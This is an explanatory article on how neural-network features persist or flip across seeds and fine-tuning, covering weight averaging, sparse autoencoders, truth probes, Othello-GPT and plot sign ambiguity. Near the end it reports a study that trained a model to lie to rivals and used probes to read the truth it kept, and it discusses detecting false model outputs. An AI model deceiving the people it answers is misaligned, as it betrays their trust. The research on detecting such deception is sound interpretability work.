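One way to test whether two networks keep their features in the same neurons is to average their weights. If neuron 5 detects wheels in both networks, the averaged neuron still detects wheels. If it detects wheels in one and fur in the other, the average may detect neither. Researchers measure the damage by the loss barrier,

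B = max [L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − λL(θ₁) − (1 − λ)L(θ₂)], taken over λ from 0 to 1,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss.

Neyshabur and colleagues used this kind of test in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They fine-tuned image classifiers from the same pretrained weights in separate runs, on data that included chest X-rays, and generally found no barrier between the runs. In 2022, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced Git Re-Basin for networks trained separately. It reorders one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before averaging their weights, and it removed most or all of the barrier between some image classifiers.

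*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) applied Git Re-Basin's methods to language models fine-tuned in separate runs. The neurons within each attention head already matched without reordering, which is the most direct evidence that neurons keep their roles during fine-tuning. Barriers still separated some of the models, which fell into a few groups that generalised differently, so a barrier doesn't prove that features have moved.

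Separately trained transformers are harder to match, because their features can rotate as well as move between neurons. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total of activations called the residual stream. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain that the stream can rotate without changing the model's output, as long as the weights that write to it and read from it rotate too. They trained small transformers from scratch and compared several ways of aligning them before averaging. The table gives the loss barriers.

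| Alignment | GPT-2-style language models | Image classifiers (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 1.69 |
| Matching the weights | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| Learned, reordering only | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.41 | 0.00 |

A barrier of 4.35 means that the averaged language model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1/77 of the probability that the original models do. Reordering alone removed much of the barrier, but the best results also required a well-chosen rotation. The rotation found by matching the weights looked almost random.

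*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) also describes averaging as usually failing on the raw weights but often working after researchers account for the symmetries. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that send each token through only some of their subnetworks.

A low barrier also doesn't prove that two networks share features. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, describe very wide networks whose averages work without reordering, after a correction to the scale of the output scores. In these cases, each network's activations lie in directions that the other's weights cancel, so both computations can run side by side. Ito and colleagues also merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing by adding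 their weights after a suitable reordering. For networks of ordinary width with a common parent, matching features are still the simpler explanation for a low barrier.

### Nine Pythia models and a random rotation

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split a network's activations into features. The encoder turns each activation vector into a long list of numbers, one per feature and nearly all zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, weighted by those numbers.

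*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether an SAE trained on one network would work on another. The main test used nine Pythia-70m models, small language models from the research group EleutherAI with the same design but different random seeds. McCann also trained much smaller transformers to track nested brackets.

Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation, and negative for anything worse. The table also gives the correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks on the same text. Each range covers several layers.

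| Measurement | Unchanged activations | After one rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, bracket models | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Explained variance, Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Feature correlation, Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

McCann hypothesizes that separately trained transformers of the same design compute the same function, but with their internal spaces randomly rotated relative to each other. For each layer and pair of networks, McCann used a single batch of text to fit the rotation that best aligned the two networks' activations on the same tokens.

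The size of a rotation in d dimensions follows from

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where I is the identity matrix and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average across the Pythia models was 31.99. Reordering the 512 axes so that none stayed in place would also give exactly 32, so McCann measured the distance to the nearest reordering as well. It was 29.6, which is what chance would produce for a random rotation.

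There is a good theoretical reason to expect something like this. If the starting weights have no preferred direction and training treats all directions alike, a trained network and any rotated copy of it are equally likely outcomes. Most language models train with optimisers that adjust each weight separately, which breaks this symmetry to some extent, so the near-random rotation is still worth measuring. The argument doesn't apply to fine-tuned models, because they all start with the parent model's orientation.

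Under McCann's hypothesis, fine-tuning rotates the whole space, so no categories change places. The fit pairs each token in one network with the same token in the other. If the fit is perfect, the distance from "June" to "July" is the same in both networks, and so is the distance from "June" to "beach".

### How much a rotation explains

The recovered scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they seem. In the bracket models, an SAE also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same average and spread in each direction as real activations. A rotation that aligns the overall cloud of activations could therefore raise the score without matching many individual features. The correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 suggest the features matched only partly.

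Another result fits the hypothesis badly. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared the decoders' feature directions. The best matches between two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. If a random rotation separated the two spaces, the best match among roughly 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should be only about 0.2. McCann interprets this as the decoders matching while the encoders read from a rotated space. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space, so it's hard to see how only one of them could have rotated. If all the SAEs started from the same random values and many features barely moved during training, their decoders would match regardless of what the models had learned. Comparing the trained SAEs with untrained ones would test this.

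The fitted rotation can also look large when little has moved. McCann compared two stages of training in one bracket model. At the input layer, the fitted rotation's distance from no rotation was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation in 64 dimensions, yet the SAE had an explained variance of at least 0.90 there without correction. The fitted rotation was probably large because the activations hardly use most of the 64 dimensions, so the fit can rotate those almost arbitrarily.

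McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Three vectors made for one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure gives only the size of the change, so it doesn't show that the effect was reversed. McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, predicts that rotating the vectors first should help if the hypothesis is right. It also says the hypothesis would be refuted by a pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters in which a rotation doesn't improve the SAE's score.

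A random rotation still plausibly explains much of the difference between seeds, especially since Theus and colleagues found a similar rotation by comparing weights. The evidence that individual features match after the rotation is weaker.

### What stays readable in fine-tuned descendants

A shared starting point doesn't hold a network still indefinitely. McCann also compared one Pythia model after 3,000 training steps with the same model after 143,000. The SAE had an explained variance of 0.91 on the model it was trained on, −0.86 on the other version, and 0.73 after a rotation. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, which means that the average cosine similarity between an axis and its rotated version was

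1 − 16.8²/1024 = 0.72,

compared with about zero between seeds. This is a single comparison at one layer, and the interval covers 98% of pretraining, far more training than most fine-tuning involves.

SAEs seem to survive ordinary fine-tuning better. The best-known evidence is a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*. McCann cites it as showing that SAEs carry over with only light further training, but others cite it as evidence that SAEs become less accurate after fine-tuning. Both could be true, since an SAE can keep working even if its errors grow.

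Token embeddings also keep their arrangement. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated the results between models. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the correlation between each base model and its instruction-tuned version was always close to 1. Each pair of tokens was compared with the same pair in the other model, so shuffling the whole vocabulary would have brought the correlation down to about zero.

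It could miss a smaller swap, though. If a fraction q of the tokens changed places at random, about (1 − q)² of the pairs would be unaffected. With q = 1%, or 200 of the 20,000 tokens, the correlation would still be about 0.98. All the months and weekdays could have changed places without visibly changing the correlation.

Lee and colleagues also found high correlations between most models of different sizes in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. A shared starting point can't explain these correlations, because the models have different numbers of dimensions. The more likely cause is similar training text, which also explains why months form a circle in calendar order. But Google's Gemma 2 models had low correlations, and in the larger Llama 3 models the output embeddings matched well but the separate input embeddings did not.

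Lee and colleagues then used the shared arrangement to move steering vectors between models. They fitted a linear map from one model's output embeddings to another's and applied it to the steering vectors. Vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models could steer the 8-billion-parameter model. This tests shared geometry more practically than reconstruction scores do, because the vectors have to change the second model's behaviour.

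Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned versions may not require such a map. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated text, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and averages the differences over 10,000 samples for each of the first five tokens. It then translates the average difference into words.

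One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone, and the words for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

Direct subtraction would be of little use if fine-tuning had randomly rotated the space, since the difference would mostly reflect the rotation. The readable words suggest that many directions kept their meanings. The average difference is the same for every input at a given position, so adding it doesn't change the geometry. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

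### Where fine-tuning disturbs features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on four tasks, with 2,000 examples for each of the first three and 50 for the last. Chopra compared each token's activations before and after fine-tuning, both directly and after passing them through an SAE made for the original model. The table gives average cosine similarities at the end of training.

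| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Safety training | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning. But the SAE may be exaggerating small changes. Each of its 262,144 features switches on only above a threshold, and many may be near-duplicates, so a slight change in the activations could turn one feature off and a similar one on. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

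However, the high similarity of the raw activations doesn't rule out a local swap. Suppose 2% of the squared length of a month's activation vector encodes which month it is. If fine-tuning moved every month to the opposite side of its circle and changed nothing else, the cosine similarity would be 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, which equals the lowest value in the table for raw activations.

For a probe, the direction of the change matters more than its size. A cosine similarity of 0.96 between vectors of equal length corresponds to a change of about 28% of that length. If the change pointed in a random direction among the model's 1,152 dimensions, it would typically shift a probe's reading by less than 1% of the vector's length. But Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in the changes at layer 7. A probe that uses that direction could be badly affected while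 most others still worked.

Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disrupted unrelated features. Features for computer code made up four of the ten features disrupted at layer 22 by the inference task (40%) and five of the 20 disrupted by the arithmetic task (25%). These counts are very small. The method also sets the totals by selecting ten disrupted features for each unusual direction of change, so the totals can't support the claim that safety training disrupts more features in early layers than in late ones. The analysis counts features that switched on or off, not features that exchanged places.

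In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models saw only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates. A model trained on all seven kinds of question still arranged the cities in the shape of a world map.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on questions that included them, mixed with some of the original data. A model trained on questions about angles could also use the new cities in other kinds of question, but one trained on questions about distances could use them only for distances.

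Fine-tuning on distance together with another task worked less well than fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone. To find where the model had placed the new cities, Park trained a probe to read coordinates from the model's representations of 4,000 original cities, then applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were almost ten times as large when fine-tuning had included distance questions. When the pretraining data included Atlantis from the start, the model placed its cities as accurately as any others.

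Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. Missing information probably wasn't the cause, because on a flat map the distances to three known cities that aren't in a line are enough to locate a fourth. He calls tasks like the distance task "divergent" because a model trained on one of them alone forms a representation that has little in common with those of models trained on other tasks. He describes the evidence as correlational, and the models are small.

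The original cities didn't trade places in these experiments. A probe could still recover the positions of original cities it hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning put the new cities outside the original map, so new items may be more likely than familiar ones to end up in the wrong place.

### How likely a swap is

A wholesale swap in ordinary fine-tuning looks very unlikely. It would have scrambled the token similarities that Lee and colleagues measured, and it would make it hard to explain why so many directions stay readable in fine-tuned models. It also has no obvious cause, since each word is related to thousands of others, and moving it would raise the loss unless the rest of the network changed to match. A swap within a small family, such as the months, would also need a cause, but it is harder to rule out because the usual overall measures could miss it.

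The most obvious cause of a swap is new data that contradict the old names, as when someone exchanges a classifier's labels. Without a contradiction, a swap is more plausible among categories that have interchangeable roles and few associations with anything else. For example, it is more plausible among arbitrary code names than among the months, which are associated with words like "ski" and "beach".

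Leaving the original data out of fine-tuning removes another constraint. If the new task depends only on the sum or difference of two items, for example, training may no longer keep the old names in their positions. The network can also drift more if it trains for a long time at a high learning rate, or if it starts from an early checkpoint, before the arrangement has settled. In Park's map models, the arrangement formed in roughly the first 15% of training and barely changed afterwards.

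Resetting layers to random values would probably raise the risk most, because it removes part of the shared starting point. Resetting both the embeddings and the head would probably be riskier than resetting only one, as with the circles for modular addition.

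## Probes that find the right axis but the wrong end

Even if fine-tuning leaves every category in place, someone reading a network can still confuse the two ends of a direction. The risk is greatest when a property has only two values, such as true and false. Swapping two points doesn't change the distance between them, so their arrangement can't show which is which. This problem affects a method for finding true statements without labels, and a version of it misled the researchers who first tried to read the board inside a network trained on the game of Othello.

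### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. CCS uses neither the model's answers nor any labels, because the researchers wanted it to work even when the answers were false and people couldn't check them.

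CCS answers each yes-no question both ways, giving a pair of statements such as x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each statement's activations into a probability p that the statement is true. The loss for one question is

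[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

and training adjusts the probe to lower the average over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5.

Multiplying the probe's weights and constant term by −1 reverses it, replacing every p with 1 − p. At a consistent solution, p(x⁺) = 1 − p(x⁻), so the reversal just swaps the two statements' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.05 and 0.95, and the loss is 0.0025 either way.

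When a pair's two probabilities don't sum to 1, the loss slightly favours low probabilities. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.13, but subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.7, which has a loss of 0.05. This bias doesn't help identify which end means "true", because the loss stays the same when the two statements swap probabilities.

### How researchers chose the sign

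Each CCS run starts from a random direction, so chance determines which end of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

Keeping the better of two scores hardly inflates these figures. With 400 test questions, a probe that guessed at random would average about 52% instead of 50%. But choosing the better score requires knowing the correct answers. A user without them could pick the wrong sign and get 28.8% accuracy instead of 71.2%.

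Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset often worked on quite different ones, and took this as evidence that models have a general representation of truth. Their description suggests that they chose the probe's sign, which determines which end counts as "true", separately for each test set. If so, the same direction could have pointed towards "true" in film reviews and "false" in general-knowledge questions without lowering the score.

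In an appendix, they describe a way to tell, without labels, which end is true. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the end where the joined statement falls is the false end. This works in principle because exchanging true and false leaves the meaning of "not" unchanged but turns "and" into "or". The method requires the model to represent the truth of joined statements correctly.

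It would be simpler to find the correct sign using a few labeled questions. If a probe is right 71.2% of the time, and is equally accurate on the labeled questions, checking it on 25 of them would reveal the correct sign about 99% of the time.

### Other features with the same loss

A more basic objection is that the direction may have nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give x⁺ a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 when it has an odd number, and give x⁻ the opposite.

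They also proved that reversing a probe's answers for any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, once a small correction has removed the bias towards low probabilities. For 600 questions, there are 2^600 possible sets, and exchanging true and false everywhere is the case where the set contains all the questions.

The proofs don't show that a linear probe could represent all these patterns or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, PCA and a standard clustering method separated the prompts by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive. So did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

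When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods found her opinion instead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. With a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, the methods found Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times.

In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. Flipping the sign of such a probe would correct its answers about companies but make its answers on the other topics wrong.

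One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what many different people believe. Adding more rules of logic to the loss may not help either, since a character's beliefs can also be consistent. For the same reason, if Alice's opinions are consistent, the test with "and" would identify what she believes, whether or not she is right.

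*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distracting features before probing. It groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately, so that a difference such as "Banana" versus "Shed" no longer dominates.

Researchers still use CCS, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on it, but newer methods outperform it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. This method scored 77.0% on mathematics problems, compared with 67.0% for CCS, and 90.9% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0%. Both CCS scores are for its best layer and the better of its two signs.

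The newer methods have not solved the problem of distracting features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When a character in the prompt randomly endorsed one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. No method was reliable across all the tests. The paper used the correct answers to choose the sign of the unsupervised probes, as was done in 2022.

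A probe's sign can also depend on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a direction that sorts affirmative statements correctly but reverses true and false for negated ones. In an early layer, this direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10% for a general direction that worked for both kinds of statement. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements agreed better with the general one in more capable models. Someone who checked an early-layer probe only on affirmative statements would have the wrong sign for every negated one.

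### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In the Othello network, the sign depends on whose turn it is. In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer from scratch on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares played, such as E3, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

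Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda noticed a neuron whose behaviour depended on the move number. On odd-numbered moves it seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and on even-numbered moves the opposite colours. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes training one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. Reversing either probe made it work well on the other player's moves, though less well in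 the corners.

The network represents a disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the two ways of labelling the squares. The table gives the error rates.

| Probe | Labels | First layer | Fourth layer | Best layer |
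|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 37.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 36.6% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 9.1% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The labels matter so much because the link between a disc's colour and whether it is "mine" or "theirs" reverses with every move. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "theirs", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then the product mt, where +1 means black and −1 means white. A disc that stays black is "mine" before one move, "theirs" before the next, then "mine" again.

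A linear probe can only compute a score of the form am + bt + c, where a, b and c are constants, and this can't match the sign of mt in all four cases. The score would have to be positive when m and t are both +1 and when both are −1, and those two scores add up to 2c. It would have to be negative in the two mixed cases, whose scores also add up to 2c, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is probably how the first successful probes worked.

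The linear probe's error rate supports this explanation. On average, about 53% of the squares are empty. A probe that labelled every empty square correctly but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%. Its error rate would be 23.5%, close to the 20.4% and 25.0% in the two studies.

This code is useful because it lets the network find legal moves for both players with one set of weights. If every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's. The network couldn't have learned the names of the colours, because exchanging black and white throughout a game, including the four starting discs, leaves the list of moves unchanged. Othello-GPT can distinguish the first player from the second, but only the rule that black moves first connects either player with a colour.

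Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the activations to test whether the network uses the mine-and-theirs code, since high probe accuracy doesn't prove that it does. They added the probe's "mine" direction for a square at each layer to turn an opponent's disc there into one of the player's own. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. This also confirms which end of the direction means "mine" and which means "theirs", because the legal moves depend on whose disc is on the square.

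Later work repeated and extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear mine-and-theirs probes were 90.8% to 99.5% accurate, depending on the layer, and worked even on a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so the network seems to have no second linear copy of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses the same labels for networks trained on several variants of the game.

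In Othello-GPT, a linear probe failed to read colours from a network with a nearly perfect record of the discs, because the labels didn't match the network's code. A CCS probe can separate true statements from false ones well and still leave the user unsure which group is which. Accuracy can show that a distinction is present, although Garg (2026) warns in *How High Is 0.6?* that a high score may reflect only information already in the input. To learn what each end of the distinction means, the user needs trusted labels, the network's outputs or interventions like the one above. Outputs are the weakest of these for a truth probe, because the probe is meant to reveal when they are false.

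### What a reversal would do to an old probe

Neither case involves fine-tuning. CCS leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and Othello-GPT learned its code from random starting weights. But if fine-tuning reversed a code like these and changed nothing else, a truth probe trained beforehand that had been right 95% of the time would be right 5% of the time. A mine-and-theirs probe trained beforehand would still classify empty squares correctly but would mislabel nearly every disc, so its accuracy would fall from 99.6% to about 53%. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the network no longer represented half the board.

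If the code reversed for only half the inputs, a truth probe would be 50% accurate, the same as if the distinction had disappeared. A linear probe for black and white pieces has this problem in Othello, where the code reverses on every other move.

A new probe fitted after fine-tuning would be as accurate as the old one was, so its score wouldn't reveal the reversal. A CCS score based on the better of the two signs wouldn't reveal it either, because it would be the same before and after fine-tuning.

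Many tools keep working on fine-tuned models, so a complete reversal is unlikely in ordinary fine-tuning. But a fixed probe can fail even when the weights don't change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. The change mostly affects the topics under discussion, while the representation of general knowledge stays the same.

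In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. Each prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and asks for it on behalf of either an ally or a rival. Jayabahu then fitted a truth probe on the ally trials alone. On the rival trials, the probe's AUROC was 0.006. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe put almost every pair in the wrong order, which it could do only if the activations still distinguished 0 from 1.

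On the ally trials, the true bit always matches the required answer, so a probe fitted on them could be reading either. On the rival trials the two are always opposite, so a probe that reads the required answer looks like a truth probe with the wrong sign. A probe that Jayabahu fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000, but it also had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. The reversal was between two kinds of trial in one trained model, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning reversed the model's own encoding.

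A second experiment shows that refitting can create an apparent reversal as well as hide a real one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights, and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each set of instructions. The new probes' AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A fixed probe, fitted only once, never scored below 0.875. For one set of instructions, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally trials. Both probes read the same activations, so the difference came from the fitting, not from a reversal inside the model.

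## How to tell a swapped representation from a flipped picture

A probe or a plot can find the right direction but reverse its ends. As a result, red and cyan may swap places between plots of a network's colour representations made before and after fine-tuning, even if no activations have changed.

### How the same activations give different plots

If two neurons have activations of (3, 4) for red, (0, 0) for grey and (−3, −4) for cyan, the three points lie on one line, so one PCA direction is enough to plot them. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives red the coordinate 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, grey 0 and cyan −5. The direction (−0.6, −0.8) gives red −5, grey 0 and cyan 5. Both directions run along the same line and capture the same amount of variation, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

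The sign of each component is arbitrary, so a plot of two components has four equally valid versions: the original, two mirror images and a half-turn. On a ring of six hues with red at the right, reversing the vertical axis exchanges yellow with magenta and green with blue. Reversing both axes exchanges every hue with its opposite.

*Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2008) warns that the arbitrary sign can affect the conclusions people draw, and proposes a way to choose it. But a fixed rule doesn't always make two plots comparable. For example, if the rule makes the entry with the largest absolute value in each direction positive, a tiny change during fine-tuning can make an entry of the opposite sign the largest, which flips the whole axis.

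Two other popular methods for drawing activations, t-SNE and UMAP, leave even more open. UMAP first gives each pair of points a weight vᵢⱼ, which is high for close neighbours and zero for points that are far apart. It then moves the points around a flat map to lower the cost

C = Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ/wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ)/(1 − wᵢⱼ))], with wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + a dᵢⱼ^(2b)),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points on the map, and a and b are constants. The cost depends on the map only through these distances, so turning or reflecting the whole map leaves it unchanged. The same is true of t-SNE.

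Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *2-MAP* that the clusters in such a map may also have several equally good arrangements. A cluster of cats and a cluster of dogs could therefore change places between two maps of the same activations. The umap-learn documentation page *UMAP Reproducibility* explains that UMAP also uses random numbers, so different runs can give different results unless the user fixes the random seed. But a fixed seed guarantees the same map only for the same activations, and fine-tuning changes the activations.

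One remedy is to draw both maps together. Liu and colleagues propose penalizing the distance between each item's positions in the two maps. Their method starts with a strong penalty and weakens it tenfold at a time until the maps fit their own data about as well as separately drawn ones. When they tried it on two unrelated datasets, the penalty became so weak that the maps no longer lined up, which is the correct result for unrelated data. umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP* describes a similar tool, in which the user lists the points that correspond.

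Aligned maps make it easier to see which items have gained or lost neighbours, but they are a poor way to look for swaps because the alignment penalty pulls items with the same name towards the same position on both maps. If moving whole clusters barely affects the rest of the loss, cats and dogs will appear in the same places on both maps whether or not they have swapped places in the network.

With PCA, a better solution is to fit the axes on the first model and use them for both. This means running the same inputs through both models, averaging the activations for each category, subtracting the first model's overall average from both sets of averages, and projecting the results onto the first model's axes. Both plots then share the same axes, so no axis can be reversed in just one of them.

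The second plot may still miss structure that lies outside its axes. When a prompt put the weekdays in a new order, the new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, so it's worth checking how much of the second model's variation the axes capture. The plot also can't show whether the hues have moved within the space or the whole space has turned.

### Comparing distances by name

The next step is to calculate the distance between every pair of categories in each model, using all the neurons, and compare the two tables of distances entry by entry. Rotations, reflections and neuron reorderings don't affect these distances, so any difference larger than the noise means the geometry of the named categories has changed.

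On a regular hexagon of hues, the correlation between the old and new distances is 0.53 if red and yellow swap places, and 1 if every hue moves one corner around the hexagon.

A single correlation can miss a small swap among many categories, as the earlier calculation for 20,000 tokens showed. Comparing the distance matrices row by row avoids this. If red and yellow have swapped, red's new distances to the other hues will match yellow's old ones, and vice versa. In every other row, only the red and yellow entries will change, by trading values.

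Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two representations in a similar way but gives a single number. Let X be the table of activations for n categories, and let H be the matrix that subtracts the average row. Then K = HXXᵀH contains the inner product of every pair of embeddings, measured from their centre. If L is the same matrix for the second model, linear CKA, the form that Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, use, is

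CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum covers all pairs i and j.

A geometry-preserving relabelling always gives a CKA of 1. To see why, note that the distances alone determine K:

Kᵢⱼ = −½(Dᵢⱼ² − rᵢ − rⱼ + m),

where rᵢ is the average of the squared distances in row i and m is the average over the whole table. A geometry-preserving relabelling leaves the distance between every two named categories unchanged, so L = K. The numerator and denominator are then both Σ Kᵢⱼ², and their ratio is 1. The same argument covers rotations and neuron reorderings, so CKA can't distinguish any of these from a network in which nothing has changed.

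Swapping red and yellow gives a CKA of 13/18, or about 0.72. The average over all 720 orders of the hues is 0.40. A random shuffle would typically score about the same, so a CKA of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the arrangement has survived.

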